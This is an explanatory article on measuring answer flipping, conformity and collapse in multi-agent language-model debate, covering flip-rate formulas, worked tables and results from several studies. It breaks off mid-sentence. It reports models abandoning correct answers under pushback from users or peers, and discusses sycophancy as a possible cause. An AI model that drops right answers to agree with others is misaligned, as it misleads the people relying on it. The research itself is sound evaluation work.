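# Measuring conformity, answer flipping and loss of diversity in multi-agent discussions

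## What is recorded in a multi-agent discussion, and what can be measured from it?

In a multi-agent discussion, several language models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers, and then answer again. Each agent is one running instance of a model, with its own prompt and message history. Most papers call this procedure multi-agent debate, although the agents usually have no assigned opposing sides and their answers tend to converge after one or two exchanges. Convergence can correct mistakes or spread them, so researchers want to know how often agents change their answers, whether they switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and whether the other agents' messages caused the change. They work this out from a record of each agent's answer in each round.

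*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure in its current form. Three copies of the model behind ChatGPT each solved a problem, saw the other two solutions, and gave an updated one. The idea came from how people check their own work by solving a problem in two ways and going back over both solutions if the results differ. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among copies that exchanged nothing was right 69.0% of the time, and the discussing group was right 81.8% of the time. On 100 grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, each with an uncertainty of about four points, so the word problems alone would not show that discussion beats a vote. Du and colleagues also reported problems on which every copy began with a wrong answer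 and the group ended with the right one, which a vote cannot do because it only chooses among answers already given.

Researchers have since applied discussion to tasks where the group's answer is a judgement. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) use it for panels of models that grade other models' output, arguing that a plain vote can be wrong even when individual members have the right answer. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that a collective bias can emerge when panels of models discuss investment recommendations or act as judges.

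### The protocol, round by round

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, run the standard form of debate with three copies of one model (a homogeneous panel) and multiple-choice questions.

1. In round 0 each agent receives only the question. It writes out its reasoning and ends with its chosen option.
2. In round 1 each agent receives the question again, together with the answers and reasoning from round 0, and answers a second time.
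3. Later rounds repeat step 2 with the latest set of answers. The experimenter fixes the number of rounds beforehand; Li and colleagues stop after round 3.
4. The answer that most agents give in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the same thing formally. With slightly simplified notation, let $q$ be the question, $N$ the number of agents, $T$ the last round, and $g_{i,t}$ the full text that agent $i$ writes in round $t$. From round 1 on,

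$$g_{i,t} \sim l_i\left(q,\; g_{i,t-1},\; \{g_{j,t-1}\}_{j \neq i}\right),$$

where $l_i$ is the agent's language model and the sign $\sim$ means that the text is a random draw from what the model could have written. The inputs are the question, the agent's own previous text and everybody else's previous text. The answer inside the text, $a_{i,t}$, is usually a single letter. All agents write at the same time from the previous round's texts, so two agents that disagree can each adopt the other's answer and still disagree one round later.

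Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that round-0 answers are independent in the sense that agents produce them without communicating, but not necessarily statistically independent. Copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to get the same questions wrong, so three matching answers in round 0 are weaker evidence than three matching answers from unrelated sources.

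Experiments differ in what agents share with each other and in how they are prompted, and both affect the results. Hao and colleagues compare agents that see only the others' answers with agents that also see the reasoning. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, passes on each verdict with at most 400 characters of reasoning, without names and in random order. Li and colleagues tell agents to defend their position unless they find "a genuine logical error" in their own reasoning, while Wynn and colleagues ask agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". Du and colleagues found that prompts which encourage agents to hold on to their own solutions produce longer discussions and better final answers. Rates of answer changing are therefore hard to compare across experiments unless the prompts match. Round numbering also varies, since Du and colleagues label the first answers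 "Round 1" and most later papers call them round 0.

The vote also needs a rule for ties, since three agents can give three different answers, and five can split two, two and one. Li and colleagues leave out any answer they cannot read, then break ties by taking the alphabetically first of the tied options. This tie rule decided 321 of 3,240 majorities in the part of their data they checked. In a follow-up experiment, they counted ties as undecided instead.

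### Temperature and the answer parser

Two things besides the model itself affect which answer letter is recorded. One is the sampling temperature. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the program picks one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable fragment. At temperature 1 it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities, and settings in between favour the probable fragments more strongly than temperature 1 does. Some randomness is useful because copies of one model that all wrote the same text would have nothing to discuss, so Li and colleagues run their three copies at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. But randomness also means that an agent may answer the same question differently on a second try without having read anything new. Temperature 0 does not fully remove this variation. Hao and colleagues used it for five copies of GPT-4o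 with identical prompts, and the copies still disagreed in round 0 on 1,048 of 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice exam questions.

The other piece is the answer parser, the rule or program that extracts a final answer from an agent's text. Li and colleagues' parser first looks for the words "Final Answer" followed by a letter. If it finds none, it tries phrases such as "the answer is C", then a letter standing alone in the closing lines, and finally the last valid option letter anywhere in the text. This last step can be wrong, since a text that ends "which rules out D" would be recorded as D. If the parser misreads an agent in one round and reads it correctly in the next, the record shows a change of answer that never happened.

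### The record

After parsing, a discussion becomes a table of agents by rounds, with one answer letter in each cell. Li and colleagues store this table with the correct answer, the identity of the model, and marks for texts that the parser could not read. The stored answers are enough to apply a different tie rule without running the models again, but trying a different parser requires the full texts.

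The following invented example has five agents, two questions and rounds 0 to 3.

| Question | Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Majority | Agents correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (right answer B) | 0 | B | B | B | C | D | B | 3 |
| | 1 | B | C | B | C | C | C | 2 |
| | 2 | C | C | B | C | C | C | 1 |
| | 3 | C | C | C | C | C | C | 0 |
| Second (right answer A) | 0 | A | D | D | D | A | D | 2 |
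| | 1 | A | A | D | D | A | A | 3 |
| | 2 | A | A | A | A | A | A | 5 |
| | 3 | A | A | A | A | A | A | 5 |

Five agents answering two questions give ten answers per round. In round 0, five of the ten are right, three on the first question and two on the second. In round 3, five are again right, all on the second question. The majority is right on one of the two questions both before and after the discussion. An experimenter who compared only these totals would conclude that the discussion had no effect.

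Yet in seven of the ten cases the agent's final answer differed from its first. On the first question, agents 1, 2 and 3 went from the right answer to a wrong one, and agent 5 went from one wrong answer to another. On the second question, agents 2, 3 and 4 went from wrong to right. Li and colleagues call it a collapse when a correct majority in round 0 ends as a wrong majority, as on the first question, and a correction when the reverse happens, as on the second.

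Changes also cancel out in real data. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 answered 200 MMLU-Pro questions. The majority was right on 152 before the discussion and 151 after it, because it went from right to wrong on six questions (collapses) and from wrong to right on five (corrections).

### Why convergence alone says nothing about quality

Both groups in the example end in unanimous agreement, one on a wrong answer and one on a right answer. Without the column of right answers, the last row of each question would not show which group was right. Du and colleagues listed among the limitations of their method that discussions usually settled on one answer, which was not necessarily correct, and that the models then affirmed it with confidence.

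In Shu's experiment, seven models from seven providers judged whether short computer programs were correct, first alone and then through three rounds of discussion. Unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% of the programs to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three, while the majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. Unanimous wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22. Before the discussion, another 16 wrong verdicts had at least one dissenting judge, which could have warned a user to check, but afterwards every wrong verdict was unanimous. These figures cover the 291 of 600 programs for which the parser could read every judge's verdict in every round, and Shu notes that easy cases are over-represented among them.

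Other experiments also show that accuracy can lag far behind agreement, though accuracy rose after discussion in some and fell in others. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested three small open models and found that accuracy rose by about one percentage point over the initial vote in two of them, with an inconclusive gain in the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when the same agents answered again without seeing each other's answers. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, some of which combined different models. After discussion, accuracy on common-sense questions fell in all ten groups, in some by less than a point, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose in six.

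*Multi-LLM Debate*, a 2024 paper by Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu, shows theoretically that when agents have similar abilities or give similar answers, discussion can settle on the majority's opinion, even if it is a misconception the models share from their training data. In the mathematical model of *Debate or Vote* (2025), a round of discussion leaves an agent's belief in the right answer unchanged on average, so most of the gain comes from voting.

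That result depends on a symmetry assumption, roughly that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside another theorem, in which the expected number of right answers rises in the next round if some answer in the group fits the truth strongly enough. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found both kinds of behaviour in two small models run under the same protocol. Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, while Qwen3-4B gained across rounds. Whether convergence is useful has to be tested for each model and type of question.

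Opinion questions have no right answer, so a researcher can count agreement and changes of position but cannot score them as correct or incorrect. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) studies 50 such questions with groups of two and three models.

### The families of measure

A **flip** is a change in an agent's answer between two stated rounds, whatever the cause. Researchers classify flips as harmful (right to wrong), beneficial (wrong to right) or between two wrong answers. The example has three harmful flips, three beneficial flips and one between wrong answers. The count can depend on which rounds are compared. An agent that goes from B to C and back to B has flipped twice if neighbouring rounds are compared, but not at all if round 0 is compared with round 3. No agent in the example changes its answer twice, so both methods give seven flips. A flip rate also depends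 on the denominator, such as all agents or only those that started out right.

**Conformity.** Conformity is a change toward the others' answer that would not have happened without exposure to it, so it is narrower than flipping. The table cannot show conformity because it has no row for what agent 2 would have answered on a second try with nothing to read. Researchers usually address this by asking for that second try. When Hao and colleagues did so, 37% of the individual answers still changed on questions where their agents disagreed. The vocabulary comes from social psychology. In Solomon Asch's line-judgement experiments of the 1950s, a person had to pick the line that matched a given one after several others had all named the same wrong line, and some people went along with the group. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) distinguished informational influence, in which a person takes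 others' answers as evidence of what is true, from normative influence, in which a person goes along to meet others' expectations. Hao and colleagues draw a parallel between this distinction and their comparison of bare answers with full reasoning, but their labels describe patterns of response, not motives inside a model.

**Influence between pairs.** A persuasion matrix has a row and a column for every agent and counts how often each agent adopted another's answer. On the first question, only agent 4 held C in round 0, and agents 2 and 5 both moved to C in round 1, so agent 4's is the only answer they could have adopted. On the second question, agent 2 moved to A when agents 1 and 5 both held it, and the record alone doesn't show how much each of them influenced the change. In both cases, agent 2 might have changed its answer anyway.

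**Diversity.** The simplest measures are the number of different answers left and how evenly the agents are spread over them. Answer entropy combines the two into one number, which is zero when all agents agree. These measures don't need a right answer, so they also work for opinion questions. Other measures estimate how many independent judgements the group still represents. These need right answers because they depend on whether the agents fail on the same questions. After twelve rounds, Batra and colleagues' three agents were equivalent to barely more than one independent voter.

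**Convergence time** is the number of rounds until a stated condition holds, so it depends on the condition chosen. If the condition is unanimity, the first question takes three rounds and the second takes two. If it is a majority that no longer changes, both converge in round 1. Batra and colleagues record the last round in which any agent changed its answer, which works even for a group that stays split three to two. *MADIAVE* (2025), which uses discussion to infer product attributes, reports that groups often agree after one or two rounds and keeps a separate category for those that never do. Convergence time also depends on how many rounds the experimenter allows, because a discussion that stops at round 3 cannot show whether an agent would have changed its answer in round 4.

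## How often does discussion turn right answers into wrong ones?

Researchers can easily count harmful flips, but the count means little until they divide it by the number of answers that could have flipped. Several ways of doing this are reasonable, and they can give very different rates for the same discussion. Changes in the group's answer need a separate count, because one agent's flip may or may not change the majority.

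### Flip rates and their denominators

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) provides useful definitions for measuring answer changes, though its FlipFlop experiment involves one model and a simulated user rather than a group. The model answers a classification question, the user replies with something like "Are you sure?", and the model either confirms its answer or changes it. Laban and colleagues then compute how often the model changed its answer overall, when its first answer was right, and when its first answer was wrong.

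The last two are conditional probabilities, and they carry over to discussions. Take an agent $i$, two stated rounds $s$ and $t$, and the right answer $a^*$. The harmful, beneficial and wrong-to-wrong flip rates are

$$h = P(a_{i,t} \neq a^* \mid a_{i,s} = a^*),$$

$$b = P(a_{i,t} = a^* \mid a_{i,s} \neq a^*),$$

$$w = P(a_{i,t} \neq a^*,\; a_{i,t} \neq a_{i,s} \mid a_{i,s} \neq a^*).$$

The FlipFlop rate for right answers is $h$. The rate for wrong answers is $b + w$, because it counts any change at all. On a yes/no question this makes no difference, since a wrong answer can only change into the right one. With more options it can mislead. Li and colleagues challenged single models with arguments for other options on MMLU-Pro questions and kept the directions apart. GPT-4o-mini replaced 11.3% of its wrong answers with the right one and 28.9% with a different wrong one. A FlipFlop rate of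 40% for wrong answers would make the model look far better at correcting itself than it was. (Most of the arguments pushed a randomly chosen wrong option, so the setup itself produced some of the wrong-to-wrong movement.)

A FlipFlop conversation usually has one first answer and one final answer, so there is only one pair of answers to compare. A discussion with three rounds has more. In the first worked question, three agents started with the right answer, B, and all three ended on C. Here is the harmful flip rate for that one question, computed in five ways:

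| Comparison | Right answers at the start | Of these, wrong at the end | Harmful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 to round 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Round 1 to round 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Round 2 to round 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All three steps pooled | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Round 0 to round 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The pooled rate is lower than the first-to-last rate because it counts agent 3 three times, twice as keeping the right answer and once as losing it. Rounds in which no agent abandons the right answer lower it further. This happens throughout the second worked question, whose three steps add ten right answers to the denominator and no flips. Over both questions the pooled rate is 3 of 16, or 19%, while the first-to-last rate is 3 of 5, or 60%. An experimenter can make the pooled rate arbitrarily small by adding rounds after a group has settled.

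Both figures are correct. The first-to-last rate measures how the whole discussion changed the answers people would otherwise have used, and the pooled rate measures the risk in a single step. Dividing by all agents (3 of 5 on the first question) or by all flips (3 of 4) gives other rates. A statement such as "agents abandoned the right answer 20% of the time" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which two rounds were compared and what the denominator was.

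### Why accuracy can fall when wrong answers flip more often

Laban and colleagues ran 67,640 conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five ways of challenging the model's answer. On average the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points, even though every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

The explanation lies in how many answers of each kind there are to flip. If a share $p$ of the first answers is right, the change in accuracy is

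$$\Delta = (1-p)\,b - p\,h.$$

GPT-4's first answers were right about 88% of the time. Out of every 100 answers, it changed about nine of the 88 right ones (10.4%) and about four of the 12 wrong ones (30.3%), and some of those four changed to another wrong answer. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. To break even, it would have had to correct about three quarters of its wrong answers. Stronger agents start with fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to lose. If $p$ is the initial accuracy, a model breaks even when the share of wrong answers it corrects is $p/(1-p)$ times the share of right answers it loses. That factor is 1 for a model that is right half the time and 9 for a model that is right nine times in ten.

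The FlipFlop rates were measured on 2023 models. They also varied greatly with the wording of the challenge. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" led to flips in 23.5% of conversations and "I don't think so, are you sure?" in 57.3%. On tasks with two labels, the flips often favored one of them. When GPT-4 judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, more than nine in ten of its flips went from "inconsistent" to "consistent", so its harmful rate depended partly on how many of the summaries were actually consistent. But the formula for $\Delta$ holds for any two rounds of any discussion, and it is useful when a paper reports only which kind of flip was more common.

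### Harmful flips in groups of three

Wynn and colleagues made the best-known case that discussion turns right answers into wrong ones. They built groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave them common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA), general exam questions (MMLU) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). On their own, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on the exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Each group discussed 100 random questions per task for two rounds, and the experimenters repeated everything with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the majority vote before and after discussion.

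| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
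| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases, seven of them on the exam questions. The group accuracies have standard errors between 0.7 and 3.9 points, and only five of the falls are larger than twice the combined standard error of the two accuracies. All five are in groups that contain Mistral-7B, and four are on the exam questions. This calculation treats the two votes as independent, although both come from the same questions and the same first answers. A paired comparison would be more precise, but the paper gives only separate standard errors.

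The evidence that discussion does harm is strong when a weak model takes part, but limited otherwise. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini finished within a point of their starting score on every task. Three copies of Mistral-7B finished at 24.4% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. Discussion may have reduced the group to guessing, but the score would also be lower if the evaluation failed to read some of its answers.

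Wynn and colleagues looked for the source of the losses by checking whether each agent's answers were right before and after each round. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. More agents went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the share going from right to wrong was larger in the second round than in the first. The paper shows these results in charts and gives no counts in its text.

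Wynn and colleagues conclude that discussion can actively mislead agents that began with the right answer. But comparing flips alone doesn't show that agents follow bad arguments more readily than good ones, for the same reason as in the FlipFlop experiment. Suppose a group is right on 94 of 100 answers, as the GPT-4o-mini group was on mathematics. If it loses 5% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, there are about five harmful flips and three beneficial ones. Harmful flips are then more common, even though the agents are ten times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. Comparing the rates $h$ and $b$ would settle the question, but that requires the counts.

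Wynn and colleagues also found that an agent with the right answer was most likely to abandon it when neither of the other two agents agreed with it, and least likely when both did. The effect varied by model and task; on mathematics, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B abandoned right answers far less often than Llama-3.1-8B. They take the pattern as a sign of social influence. The same pattern would appear if agents tended to be alone in their answers on questions they found hard, and would have answered differently on a second try anyway. The experiments with a re-ask control help separate these two explanations.

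They did test one possible cause, sycophancy, which is the tendency of models trained on human approval to agree with whoever is speaking. In political science, paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias, so they told the agents to maximise a total payoff, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. This did not significantly reduce harmful flips, and in many cases they increased. But a prompt that asks for correctness is a weak intervention, so this result doesn't show whether training could do better.

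### From agents to the group's answer

In a group of three, the flips that Wynn and colleagues found most likely often have the least effect on the group's answer. If one agent is right and the other two agree on a wrong answer, the majority is already wrong, and it stays wrong if the lone agent joins them. If two agents are right and one is wrong, the majority becomes wrong when one of the right agents switches to the wrong agent's answer. If all three are right, two agents have to switch to the same wrong answer to produce a wrong majority.

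Flips from one wrong answer to another can also cause a group to lose the right answer. In round 1 of the first worked question, agent 2 moved from B, the right answer, to C, and agent 5 moved from D to C, which gave C a three-to-two majority. Without agent 5's move, B and C would have tied at two votes each, and the alphabetical tie rule would have kept B. Measures of harmful flips don't count agent 5's move because its answer was wrong both before and after.

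For these reasons Li and colleagues score the group directly. They classify each question by whether the round-0 majority was right and whether the final majority was right, which gives four cells. Two of them are collapse and correction. They call the other two preserved (right before and after) and unrepaired (wrong before and after). Here are the four cells for the GLM-4.6 run:

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
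|---|---|---|---|
| Round-0 majority right | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Round-0 majority wrong | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The row totals give the accuracy before discussion, 76.0%, and the column totals give the accuracy after it, 75.5%. The change is the number of corrections minus the number of collapses, divided by the number of questions. Many different tables produce the same half-point drop, from one collapse and no corrections to 49 collapses and 48 corrections.

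The **conditional collapse rate** is the share of right majorities that end wrong, here 6 of 152, or 3.9%. The correction rate is the share of wrong majorities that end right, here 5 of 48, or 10.4%. The group was more than twice as likely to correct a wrong majority as to lose a right one, but accuracy still fell because it started with three times as many right majorities. Some papers divide collapses by all questions instead, which here gives 3.0%. That figure also depends on how many right majorities a model starts with, so a model that starts with few will show few collapses even if it often abandons them.

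### Collapses and corrections across models

Li and colleagues' main count covers 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions with six models and includes 253 collapses. Four small open models that they ran locally account for 6,525 of the debates and 251 of the collapses. The other two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, each had one collapse in 200 debates. The correction rates and accuracy changes in the table are calculated from Li and colleagues' counts.

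| Model | Debates | Collapses | Share of right majorities lost | Corrections | Share of wrong majorities repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 8.5% | 98 | 9.9% | +0.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 10.2% | 174 | 16.3% | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 5.1% | 461 | 39.0% | +19.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 5.4% | 71 | 49.3% | +34.0 points |

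Corrections outnumber collapses for all four models, but by very different margins. For Llama-3.1-8B, 184 changed verdicts produce a net gain of only 12 correct ones. Qwen3-4B accounts for more than half of the 804 corrections, so totals across the four models mostly reflect that model.

The models also answered different pools of questions, so the rows do not rank them. Phi-4-mini's pool consists of questions on which it readily changed its answer when challenged. Li and colleagues chose such pools without looking at any debate, but the collapse rate on ordinary questions may well be lower.

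Li and colleagues open their paper with two models that suggest groups that revise their answers more don't necessarily lose more right majorities. Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same revision rate during debate (0.705 and 0.726), but Sonnet lost 2.15% of its right majorities and Llama lost 8.46%. The point is probably right, but this pair is weak evidence for it. Sonnet ran in only 120 debates, 93 of which began with a right majority, and it lost that majority in two. The 95% interval for Sonnet's rate is 0.6% to 7.5%, which overlaps Llama's (6.9% to 10.3%).

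The same data include a better-measured pair, GPT-4o-mini and Haiku 4.5, which revised at similar rates (0.458 and 0.512) over about 500 debates each. GPT-4o-mini lost 2.35% of its right majorities (interval 1.2% to 4.6%), while Haiku lost 11.2% (interval 8.5% to 14.6%). Haiku's first majority was right more often (82.2% against 68.5%), so a strong start does not guarantee that a model will avoid collapse. Across nine models, the rank correlation between revision rate and conditional collapse rate was only 0.33, which could easily be chance in a sample that small.

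The collapse rate can also vary for the same model. On MMLU-Pro, three copies of Mistral Small 4 lost 4 of 140 right majorities after three rounds and 7 after a fourth. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they lost 20 of 120 right majorities and corrected 21 of the other 78 questions. About a fifth of the group's verdicts changed between right and wrong, but accuracy rose only from 60.6% to 61.1%, a net gain of one question. Excluding the four questions that had no valid first majority changes that to a net loss of one.

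Li and colleagues also tested three mixed panels, which can be compared with Wynn and colleagues' groups. On 200 MMLU-Pro questions, a panel of Mistral Small 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 5 collapses and 19 corrections, a net gain of 14 questions. The other two panels gained 6 and 0. But each panel started with 20 to 28 ties, and counting these as undecided raises the three gains to 22, 8 and 7. Because each panel was run only once and the gains depend heavily on how ties are counted, the result shows only that mixing models does not always reduce accuracy.

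### What it costs to stop a discussion

If discussion destroys some right answers, an obvious remedy is to stop it in the risky cases and keep the first majority. Li and colleagues call this freezing, and they test freezing rules by what they call signed replay. They take the stored debates, pretend that the rule had been in force, and replace the final majority with the round-0 majority wherever the rule would have fired. If the debate was a collapse, the rule has prevented it. If it was a correction, the rule has lost it. The score of a rule is

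$$U = w_{\text{coll}} \times \text{collapses prevented} \;-\; w_{\text{corr}} \times \text{corrections lost},$$

where the weights express how bad each kind of error is. With both weights at 1, dividing $U$ by the number of debates gives the change in accuracy. No model has to run again, because the round-0 answers are already in the record. That works only for rules that end the discussion. A rule that changed what agents read would alter their later answers, and the stored debates could not tell us how.

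Freezing all 6,525 debates from the four open models prevents all 251 collapses but loses all 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 correct answers, or 8.5 points of accuracy. Freezing every debate is the same as taking the first-round vote, so this loss equals what discussion had gained over voting. A researcher who scored freezing rules by collapses alone would still choose this policy, the worst available, because no rule can prevent more collapses.

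Whether freezing everything is worthwhile depends on how much worse a collapse is than a missed correction. Overall, freezing breaks even when a collapse counts as 3.2 times as bad (804/251). The break-even ratio is about 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6 for Phi-4-mini, 9 for Qwen3-4B and 24 for Qwen3-8B. Someone who thinks losing a right answer is twice as bad as failing to fix a wrong one should therefore let the two Qwen models discuss and use a vote for the other two. Li and colleagues ask researchers to declare the weights before choosing a rule, since otherwise almost any rule can be made to look good afterwards.

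Li and colleagues tested a more selective rule, meant to prevent collapses while keeping the corrections. They trained a classifier to estimate the risk of collapse from how easily the agents changed their answers when challenged before the debate, then tuned its threshold on three of the models and tested it on the fourth. The tuned rule never stopped a debate, because on the training models every threshold low enough to stop any debates lost more correct answers than it saved. A simpler rule, which stopped a debate whenever the flip rate under challenge reached 0.70, prevented 97 collapses but lost 280 corrections. Even tuning the threshold on the test model, which is impossible in practice, gained at most 0.15 points.

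Waiting for the first round helps a little more, since most collapses begin there. Li and colleagues replayed another set of 1,255 debates under a rule that goes back to the first majority answer if the majority changes in round 1. The rule prevented 74 collapses but lost 56 corrections, a net gain of 18 debates, or 1.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. All 129 collapses in that set came from four runs of Qwen models whose responses mostly broke off before they stated a final answer. When Li and colleagues reran those four with reasoning switched off, the set had 22 collapses and 23 corrections, and the rule produced a net loss of one debate.

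A change of majority in round 1 looks the same whether the group is losing the right answer or finding it. A useful stopping rule would need a sign of which is happening, and neither the pre-debate challenge nor the round-1 majority provides one.

### Reasoning models

The models in most of these experiments write a short explanation and then an answer, but newer models often work through a long chain of reasoning first. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues tested eleven combinations of reasoning model and task, seven on MMLU-Pro and four on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Collapses and corrections occurred in all eleven, so a long chain of reasoning does not always keep a model from abandoning a right answer. The follow-up also has a variant in which agents revise without seeing each other, which helps show how much of the change is due to the other agents.

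In these runs, a tie counts as undecided, and a question that goes from a right majority to undecided counts as a collapse. Some questions therefore start with neither a right nor a wrong majority. The fourth column gives their outcomes, which can be derived from Li and colleagues' totals.

| Model and task | Right majorities lost | Wrong majorities repaired | Undecided at first, right at the end | Accuracy |
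|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, MMLU-Pro | 43 of 1,384 | 78 of 488 | 46 of 128 | 69.2% → 73.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort, MMLU-Pro | 33 of 1,491 | 49 of 402 | 32 of 107 | 74.6% → 77.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 9 of 754 | 7 of 212 | 11 of 34 | 75.4% → 76.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU-Pro | 87 of 472 | 42 of 344 | 45 of 184 | 47.2% → 47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | 72 of 1,037 | 22 of 80 | 91 of 207 | 78.3% → 81.4% |
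| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, MATH | 7 of 1,155 | 20 of 61 | 58 of 108 | 87.2% → 92.6% |

The two runs of gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro come closest to testing the effect of reasoning, since they differ only in reasoning effort. With more effort, the first answers were better and both kinds of change were rarer. Collapses fell from 3.1% to 2.2% of right majorities, and corrections fell from 16.0% to 12.2% of wrong ones. The gain from discussion also shrank, from about four points to about two and a half.

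Counting only collapses and corrections can leave out much of how discussion changes accuracy. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, lost 87 right majorities on MMLU-Pro and corrected 42 wrong ones, a net loss of 45. Its accuracy did not change, because 45 questions that started undecided ended with a right majority. On MATH, most of the gain for both models in the table came from split groups settling on the right answer. The two-by-two table has no cell for these cases when ties count as undecided.

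These are open models of at most 32 billion parameters at low and medium effort, and two of the MMLU-Pro rows (R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the medium-effort run) passed only the looser of the study's two quality checks. There is little evidence on stronger reasoning models. In Li and colleagues' main set, a run of DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning switched on had no collapses on MMLU-Pro, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be as high as 2.5% of right majorities.

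## How much answer changing comes from random sampling alone?

Because agents sample their answers, every flip, collapse or correction rate includes some changes that the discussion did not cause. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate the rates to expect if agents ignored each other, and can check them by asking the same question again.

### The flip rate with no influence

Suppose an agent answers a question correctly with probability 0.7 and chooses the wrong options X and Y with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. If it answers twice independently, the chance of each pair of answers is the product of their probabilities.

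| First answer | Second: right | Second: X | Second: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 14% | 7% | 70% |
| X | 14% | 4% | 2% | 20% |
| Y | 7% | 2% | 1% | 10% |

If an agent gives three possible answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, two independent answers match 49 + 4 + 1 = 54% of the time, so the agent flips 46% of the time. In general, the chance that two independent answers differ is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$.

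The harmful flip rate is 21/70, or 30%, and the beneficial flip rate is 21/30, or 70%. Another 13% of wrong answers change into the other wrong answer. The agent's accuracy is 70% both times, because it moves from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right (21% of the time each). The flip rates alone make the agent seem able to distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers, since it abandons most of its wrong answers and keeps most of its right ones.

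This holds for any accuracy $p$. Harmful and beneficial flips each occur with probability $p(1-p)$, so the beneficial rate is $p/(1-p)$ times the harmful rate. That is the break-even factor from the formula for $\Delta$, so sampling alone leaves expected accuracy unchanged. It also explains part of the FlipFlop result, because any model that is right more than half the time should by chance change its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Sampling alone does not explain GPT-4's loss of 6.4 points in that experiment, because fresh draws would on average have gained as many right answers as they lost.

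The symmetry gives a rough test for discussions too. If the round-0 majority and the final majority were two draws from the same distribution, collapses and corrections would be about equally common, and the difference between them would rarely exceed twice the square root of their sum. In Li and colleagues' data, the difference for Llama-3.1-8B is 12 and the square root of the sum is about 14, so chance could easily explain it. For Qwen3-4B, the difference is 411 and the square root is about 23, so chance could not explain it. A small difference doesn't prove that the changes were random, because real influence could also push equally in both directions.

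Real questions also differ in difficulty. Let $p$ now vary from question to question, with mean $\mu$. Then

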